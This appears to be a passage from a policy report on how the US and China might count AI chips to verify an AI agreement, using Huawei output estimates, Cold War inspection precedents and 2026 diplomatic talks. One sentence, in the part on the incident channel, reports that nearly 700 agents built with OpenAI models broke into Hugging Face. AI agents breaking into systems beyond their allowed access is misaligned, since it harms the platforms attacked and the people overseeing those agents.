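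Other American companies reveal less. AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure, though it said the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Meta has disclosed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably old and weak. Microsoft has said little about the number of its Maia chips. The government's holdings are also only partly public. El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, but the intelligence agencies do not publish an inventory.

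Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates with a range that Epoch considers 90 percent likely to contain the true number. The top of the range is usually about twice the bottom. The database counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and does not subtract those that owners have retired. A treaty would need a more careful count of which chips are running and which have been retired.

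### Estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei does not publish sales figures for its Ascend chips. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, has claimed that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report, notes that the claim came without sales figures or independent verification. Even if true, the claim would not show that Huawei sold many chips, because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had confirmed that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

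The published estimates therefore come from officials, analysts and people who spoke to reporters without giving their names. Two models matter for 2025, the older 910B, which has one die, and the 910C, which has two. Epoch AI compares these estimates, and the last column converts them into dies:

| Source of the 2025 estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 |
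| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – | at least 600,000 |
| Bernstein, a financial research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 | about 1,400,000 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. Analysts' estimates for 2024 were closer together. Most put the number of 910Bs between 400,000 and 450,000, although the Financial Times reported 200,000.

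Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it is much more detailed. Huawei's revenue also gives some support to the higher numbers. Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Divided among 800,000 chips, that is about $9,400 each, close to the roughly $8,500 that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, got for its main AI chip. If Huawei had sold only 200,000, the average would have been $37,500, more than the price of a much faster H100. The revenue may include servers, which would lower the price per chip, but servers would have to make up most of the revenue for 200,000 to be plausible.

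Epoch AI's range for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The range is hard to believe because it is narrower than Epoch's usual range for companies that disclose more. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would fall far below it even if all of them were 910Cs. The range seems to reflect uncertainty around the analysts' numbers and the chips' specifications more than the possibility that the analysts are wrong in the same way.

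Most figures for 2026 are plans. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend chips, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Later, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected about 1.5 million chips, twice as many as in 2025, with about half from the new Ascend 950 series, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). The two totals aren't directly comparable, because one counts dies and the other counts chips. If most of the chips in the first plan had two dies, 1.6 million dies would make well under 1.5 million chips.

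The 2026 forecasts also seem somewhat inconsistent. Revenue of $12 billion from 1.5 million chips would average $8,000 per chip, less than in 2025, even though the price of the main new model had reportedly risen by about 20 percent. One of the forecasts may be out of date, or the 1.5 million chips may include many cheap ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's new dies, gets substantially fewer good dies from each silicon wafer than TSMC does from similar processes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SMIC processes 40,000 wafers a year for Huawei, each with room for 60 dies. Huawei would get 720,000 good dies at a yield of 30 percent and 1.2 million at 50 percent. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers but assumed a 50 percent yield when it was really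 30 percent would overestimate the number of good dies by two thirds.

An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its dies, and Huawei has depended on imported HBM. If Huawei had 1.2 million good dies but only enough memory for 400,000 two-die chips, it could finish those chips and would have to store the remaining 400,000 dies. One analyst could then correctly report 1.2 million dies and another 400,000 chips.

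Stockpiles also make it harder to tell when a chip was made. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls, so a chip that Huawei finished in 2025 may contain a die that TSMC made earlier. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which would explain its low figure. Bloomberg's sources included dies in stock. Chip accounting would need a rule for counting imported dies before the first count, or the same die might be counted once in the opening stock of parts and again as a new Chinese chip.

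The people making the estimates may also want a particular result. A low estimate of Chinese production suggests that American export controls are working, which suits the officials who run them. Nvidia has lost its Chinese customers to those controls and would benefit from a high estimate. Either estimate could still be right, but these interests are a good reason to prefer estimates published with their assumptions about the number of wafers, dies and memory stacks.

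Outsiders know Nvidia's output much more precisely than Huawei's in percentage terms, but in absolute terms they could miss more computing power at Nvidia. Published estimates of Huawei's output for all of 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips. The estimate of Nvidia's sales for a single quarter of 2026 has a range of about 650,000 chips, and Nvidia's best chips are roughly four times as powerful as Huawei's. The absolute error would be important under a treaty that capped both countries at the same number of chips.

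### What can be seen in China

Openness also varies within China. Cambricon, whose shares trade in Shanghai, publishes an exact count of the chips it made and sold, which Nvidia does not. This is already a simple form of chip accounting. In 2025 Cambricon made 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, so its stock grew by 10,237 over the year.

The published totals cover all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that about 7,200 of the chips sold in 2025 were small chips, which leaves about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. The estimate assumes that the roughly 14,000 more chips Cambricon sold than made in 2024 were also small chips, though some could have been older stock. This assumption has little effect on the 2025 estimate, because removing the small chips changes the total by only 6 percent.

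The bigger limitation is that the best Chinese figures, Cambricon's, cover only a small part of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that a Siyuan 590 has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the 110,000 sold in 2025 were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. Huawei's output had perhaps 18 times as much computing power.

Nvidia's financial reports used to reveal much more about China, including a large part of its new computing power. The company sold versions of its chips there that complied with American export rules, and it told investors how much of its revenue came from China. Analysts estimated that it shipped about a million of one version, the H20, in 2024, the year it was introduced. In the spring of 2025 Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth, or roughly 350,000 to 460,000 chips at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

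The United States banned the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia later reported a quarter with no H20 sales. Nvidia also assumes no revenue from data center chips in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027. The controls have made China buy more of its chips from Huawei, which publishes less than Nvidia, so they have probably made China's total harder to estimate.

### Smuggled and rented chips

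Nvidia's revenue includes sales of chips that smugglers later take to China. The worldwide count is therefore right, but it lists these chips under the wrong country. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips, but these cases cover only the shipments that investigators found.

Even modest smuggling would affect the Chinese count more than the American one. If smugglers brought 100,000 H100s into China in 2025, they would add almost a fifth to the computing power that Huawei supplied that year. Subtracting the same 100,000 from worldwide sales of more than 10 million would change that total by 1 percent. This is much less than the error already in the total, so an American official could not find the missing chips by looking for a gap in Nvidia's accounts.

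Rented chips raise a different problem, because a Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without moving them to China. The chips do not appear in China's imports, and even a perfect inspection of every building in China would not find them. Whether they should count depends on what an agreement limits. They would count as Malaysia's under a limit on the chips in each country. Checking a limit on what Chinese companies can use to train AI models would also require the data center's customer records, which are private and might not help if the customer was a shell company.

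The same problem exists for American companies that use data centers abroad. Their annual reports give some idea of what they spend on computing, but usually not of how many chips they use in each country.

### Why Chinese bodies withhold data or object to tracking

The best-known case of an open record becoming less open is that of Chinese supercomputers. China used to enter its fastest machines in the Top500, an international ranking based on a standard test. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then first on the list, and in 2019 and 2021 it restricted exports to more Chinese supercomputing organizations. By late 2021 foreign specialists believed that China had two machines faster than any on the list, but their operators had entered neither.

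Many specialists infer from the timing that China stopped entering its best machines in the Top500 to avoid more export controls. A laboratory that depends on foreign parts has reason not to advertise what it built with them. But military secrecy would also explain the silence, as would a wish to hide which Chinese companies could now make the processors. Washington also probably did not learn about Tianhe-2 from the Top500, since China had itself publicized the machine.

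There is stronger evidence that information about Huawei's supply chain led to new controls. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. A few months later the United States tightened its rules for companies that make advanced chips for others. This gave Huawei a good reason not to publish a list of its parts, although it was not a punishment for openness, because Huawei had not volunteered the information. An Ascend production report that included the sources of the dies and memory would show American officials which suppliers to cut off next.

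A total alone would reveal less, but Huawei might have other reasons to withhold it. A high total could persuade Washington to restrict more of the equipment SMIC uses, and a low one could worry customers waiting for their orders. Huawei has not publicly given either reason. It does publish information when that helps it. In September 2025 it announced three years of future Ascend models, which Bloomberg treated as a break with its usual secrecy.

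The Chinese government has been more explicit about tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The agency pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to explain itself and submit documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency's announcement included no technical evidence of any.

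China's stated motive was security, and its objection resembles the Soviet fear that inspection would also reveal targets. A device that confirms a chip's location could help verify an agreement. But if the device can also switch the chip off, the country that controls it could shut down another country's data centers in a crisis. The lawmakers' proposals were real, whether or not the H20 contained such a device.

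The Wall Street Journal's sources described another motive. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, and other senior officials reportedly felt insulted when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. The same sources said regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips while raising security concerns in public. Ding also reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

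If this account is right, the security complaint was also useful for getting Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. The complaint may still have been sincere, since a government that fears a remote shutdown has good reason to want its own chips. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the private instructions.

The dispute over the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, suggests that foreign control was a practical concern as well as a talking point. According to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, the United States had licensed exports of the chip to China, but customs disputes and American demands to control how buyers used it delayed deliveries. Chinese officials were also recommending domestic alternatives, so it is hard to tell how many H200s Chinese companies would have bought without the American demands.

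## Applying Cold War verification to AI chip accounting, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI, and most include some way of counting chips. The plans draw heavily on nuclear arms control. The United States and China have not adopted any of them, so nobody knows how well they would work between two rivals.

### What states would declare and check

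The closest precedent for chip accounting is probably the inspection of civilian nuclear material, not a missile treaty. In the system Baker describes, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors take measurements to check those accounts. For AI chips, he considers three kinds of cheating: diverting chips to undeclared sites, running them there, and tampering with chips at known sites.

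An early version of the nuclear verification system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and suggests that states start with a limited system for AI that they can expand quickly.

Baker also thinks states could agree to disclose where their data centers are, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities. To protect other secrets, he wants researchers to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing the owner's data. Such methods would protect American and Chinese companies equally, but they would not help the country that starts with less information about the other.

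*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. Five need little or none: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The other five need access to data centers, chip factories or AI companies, or special features on the chips. The review does not adjust the methods for countries that are harder to watch, but its list of evasion techniques suggests that some would work better on some countries than on others. For example, a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, can defeat customs analysis.

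*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners used them. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

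This draft comes closest to addressing unequal openness, because it supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China. Each would gather its own evidence and decide whether it was satisfied, much as the superpowers did under the 1972 agreements. One country could put more effort into verification than the other, but the arrangement would not give them equal information. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

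*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft treaty. Seven have a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The comparison covers technical feasibility but leaves out sovereignty and commercial objections, where unequal openness would probably cause the most trouble.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures that give reason to doubt that the missing chips are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese chips might therefore leave out many others.

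Some newer work is less ambitious. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look at checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who has them and what they are doing. They think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. But the checks would cover chips under American export controls, so they would do little to reveal how many chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

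### Cold War remedies applied to chips

Between 1955 and 1992, negotiators tried six main ways of making inspection fair, or at least good enough. Each could count some AI chips and would miss others:

| Remedy | What it could count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Chips in the buildings that inspectors choose to visit | Chips in buildings nobody has declared |
| Trial zones | Chips in one agreed area or data center | Chips elsewhere, or moved out before the visit |
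| Satellites | Large data centers, with a rough idea of their power use | The chips themselves and many small sites |
| Declared totals | The whole stock, including spares | Whatever a state leaves out |
| Portal monitoring | New chips leaving a known plant | Older chips and chips from other plants |
| Shared data | Every registered chip, even after it crosses a border | Chips that nobody registered |

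Equal inspection quotas would favor the country with more data centers, because its inspectors would have fewer foreign sites to cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 400 large data centers and China has 100, that five in each country have false declarations, and that each side can make 20 visits a year. If they choose sites at random, the Americans have a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one of the false Chinese sites, while the Chinese have a 23 percent chance of visiting a false American one. If quotas were based on size, as in the Open Skies Treaty, China would get 80 visits a year and the United States 20, and the two chances would be almost equal. But an American president might have trouble justifying that difference to the Senate.

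A trial zone would be a poor way to count chips, because workers could truck them out. It would be more useful for practice, like the trial zone the United States suggested in 1956. The modern equivalent might be one ordinary commercial data center in each country, where inspectors could learn to check the number and type of chips without seeing what customers were running. This would fit Baker's advice to start small. Both governments would also have to keep the trial separate from harder questions, which the West did not do with the Arctic in 1957.

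Satellites need the least cooperation, and both countries have them. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A country could therefore spread 500,000 H100-equivalents over 100 sites of 5,000 each and keep every site below that threshold. Dispersal would make it harder to train one large model on all the chips, but they could still run existing models. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 1/600 of the number satellites can reliably detect at one site.

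The line also moves as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the performance per watt of AI chips rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a building with the computing power of 10,000 H100s could have that of 40,000 three years later without using more electricity. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for data centers.

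*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still suggests using satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, to choose suspect sites for inspectors to visit. An airplane might take sharper infrared pictures than a satellite, so a version of Open Skies could play a small part in chip accounting.

Declared totals would include spare chips in warehouses, where satellites cannot see them, but somebody has to check those totals. With some work, outsiders could check an American total against company accounts. They could not easily reject a Huawei figure for 2025 anywhere between 200,000 and 800,000 chips, because published estimates span that range. The Vienna troop talks had a similar problem, though the gap was much smaller in percentage terms.

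A false total is harder to maintain if it has to match someone else's records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China declares 600,000 new chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each, which would require 4.8 million stacks. If the memory makers' records show that they delivered 6.4 million, China has to explain the other 1.6 million, enough for another 200,000 chips. Those stacks might be in storage or in undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, none of them Chinese. The check would miss smuggled stacks, however, and would become less useful as Chinese companies made more of their own memory.

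Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because missiles are long and inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant rather than at the gate, probably when workers join the dies to the memory. Few plants in the world can do this for advanced chips, so inspectors would have few sites to cover.

Inspecting the plants would be politically awkward, though. TSMC does most of this work for American chip designers in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. To count Nvidia's output, China would have to either send inspectors by agreement with a government it does not recognize or accept someone else's count. Americans would have to enter plants that supply Huawei, where they might learn how many dies fail. That would help American officials decide which factory equipment to restrict next.

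Countries could share data through a common registry with one entry per chip. If a chip moved from Texas to Malaysia, only the location in its entry would change, so the United States and Malaysia would not both count it. Malaysia could confirm that the chip had arrived. Smaller countries could use the registry to check compliance with the agreement without running their own intelligence services, as they could with shared photographs under the Open Skies Treaty.

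A full registry would also list each country's data centers, which could help someone plan an attack on them. The two countries could reduce this danger by exchanging sealed entries and letting inspectors open a few at random. If the opened entries matched the chips on site, that would suggest the rest of the registry was accurate, but inspectors would still need another way to find unregistered chips.

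### When the open country has more to explain

A country may publish far more than its rival and still leave outsiders unsure about more chips. In this invented example, outsiders know the open country's stock to within 10 percent and the closed country's to within 50 percent:

| Invented example | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock | 10 million chips | 1 million chips |
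| Possible error | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Chips in doubt | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Computing power per chip | 4 | 1 |
| Computing power in doubt | 4 million | 500,000 |

The open country has between 9 and 11 million chips, a possible error of 1 million in either direction. The closed country has between 500,000 and 1.5 million, a possible error of 500,000. The open country therefore has twice as many chips in doubt, even though the estimate of its stock is five times as accurate in percentage terms.

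The difference is larger for computing power. If each of the open country's chips is four times as powerful as each of the closed country's, as Nvidia's best chips are compared with Huawei's, the open country has eight times as much computing power in doubt. At these error rates, the closed country would have more in doubt only if its chips together had more than a fifth of the open country's computing power. In the example, it would need more than 8 million of its weaker chips.

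The terms of the agreement determine whether the doubt causes trouble. Suppose both countries accept a ceiling of 10.5 million chips. The closed country is far below it even if it has 1.5 million, but the open country might be above it. The open country's officials would therefore have to produce better records, and they could not honestly answer that they already publish more than anyone else.

If both countries promised to cut their chip stocks by 20 percent, the closed country's cut would be harder to verify. The open country would scrap 2 million chips, and the estimate of its stock would fall from 9–11 million to 7.2–8.8 million, a drop outsiders could see. The closed country would scrap 200,000, and the estimate of its stock would move only from 500,000–1.5 million to 400,000–1.2 million. Inspectors could watch workers destroy all 200,000 and still not know whether 300,000 or 1.3 million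 were left.

A strict ban would need a much more accurate count of the chips in both countries. Scher and colleagues write that frontier AI development takes thousands of chips. If that is right, a count with an error of 500,000 could miss enough chips for many forbidden projects, and it would hardly matter that the other country's error was twice as large.

### How far the parallel holds

The closest parallel with the Cold War is the fear that an opponent will exploit what it learns, whether about Soviet air bases then or Huawei's suppliers now. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman modeled may be worse for chips than it was for bombers, because export controls are much cheaper and safer to use than bombs.

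On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The new measures also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would not reassure Beijing about disclosing its computing resources, because a Chinese official who had just handed over a list of such rentals would have regretted it.

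The gains would also be unequal, as in 1955. If both countries published their chip production by model and factory, China would learn some useful details about an industry it can already follow in outline, while the United States would get its first reliable figure for Huawei's production.

Chips are harder to count than Cold War weapons because they are small and easy to move, and their numbers change quickly. The SALT II figures were more than seven months old when the two governments signed them, but they were still a good guide to how many silos each side had. If Nvidia sells 1.5 to 2.2 million chips in a quarter, dating two declarations a month apart could change the worldwide total by 500,000 to 730,000. A treaty would need a common date for declarations and regular updates, or the two sides could spend years arguing about chips that were merely in transit.

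Most AI chips have civilian uses, unlike the SS-20 missile, so finding a chip would not be evidence of cheating. A forbidden training run can use the same chips as a permitted customer service program, so for some agreements inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. They would therefore be examining the business of companies that had nothing to do with the military.

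Nuclear material is a better precedent than missiles because, like AI chips, uranium has civilian uses, and inspectors have kept accounts of it for decades without closing power stations. But the treaty behind most of those inspections lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so the precedent mainly shows that states without such weapons will accept inspection. The United States and China would each be asking the other to accept inspection as an equal.

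Shared supply chains should make counting AI chips easier than counting missiles was in the Cold War, because chipmakers in many countries depend on the same few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. No Dutch company sold parts to both sides' missile factories during the Cold War. Suppliers like ASML have records that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. However, most of them are in countries allied with the United States or close to it, and several already follow American export controls, so China could reasonably doubt their neutrality.

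The two supply chains are also separating. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they built up their own chip industry. Foreign suppliers' records will therefore cover less of China's stock.

China is still far easier to observe than the Soviet Union was. In 1955 an American could hardly buy a decent map in Moscow. Today investors can read exact production figures for Cambricon, engineers can take apart a Huawei chip, and anyone with enough money can buy a satellite image of a Chinese data center. American analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, but they know roughly what the chips can do.

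The Open Skies dispute helps explain why China might refuse an equal exchange of chip data, but it offers little guidance on how inspectors would count the chips. The nuclear accounts in Baker's study are more useful for that, because they track a material that, like chips, has civilian uses, moves between countries and is easy to hide in small amounts.

### The talks since September 2026

The two governments have made much less progress than the researchers. Trump and Xi put AI on the agenda at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Before the talks began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that concerns about access, verification and security could easily disrupt them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

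The announcement came during that visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence." The two countries said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention verification or chips. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement also left open which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

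An incident channel may help in a crisis, but it does not verify an agreement. The US-Soviet commission of 1972 had agreed limits to discuss, and each side could check them with its own photographs. The United States and China have so far agreed to no limits on AI chips.

The channel could also run into unequal openness. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. News of American incidents often becomes public anyway. The press reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Chinese officials could read about it without the channel. If Chinese incidents are less likely to become public, American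 officials would learn more than Chinese officials from an honest exchange of reports.

In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such exchanges could eventually help with verification, since inspectors would need tests that both sides trusted, but they would not reveal how many models or chips either country had.

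Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chip accounting would not help, because an inspector could count every processor in a command center and still not know whether an officer had thought about an AI recommendation before approving it.

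The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. This would make chip accounting somewhat simpler, because more of American companies' chips would be in the United States, but he did not present it as a step toward verification.

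Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has reason to avoid a limit that would keep it behind, as does the leader if a limit would let its rival catch up.

Researchers from the two countries are continuing to work on verification without their governments. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They suggest turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and developing the tools in ways both countries trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

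By the end of November, neither government had announced an exchange of chip totals, a trial inspection or any other means of verification, and the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
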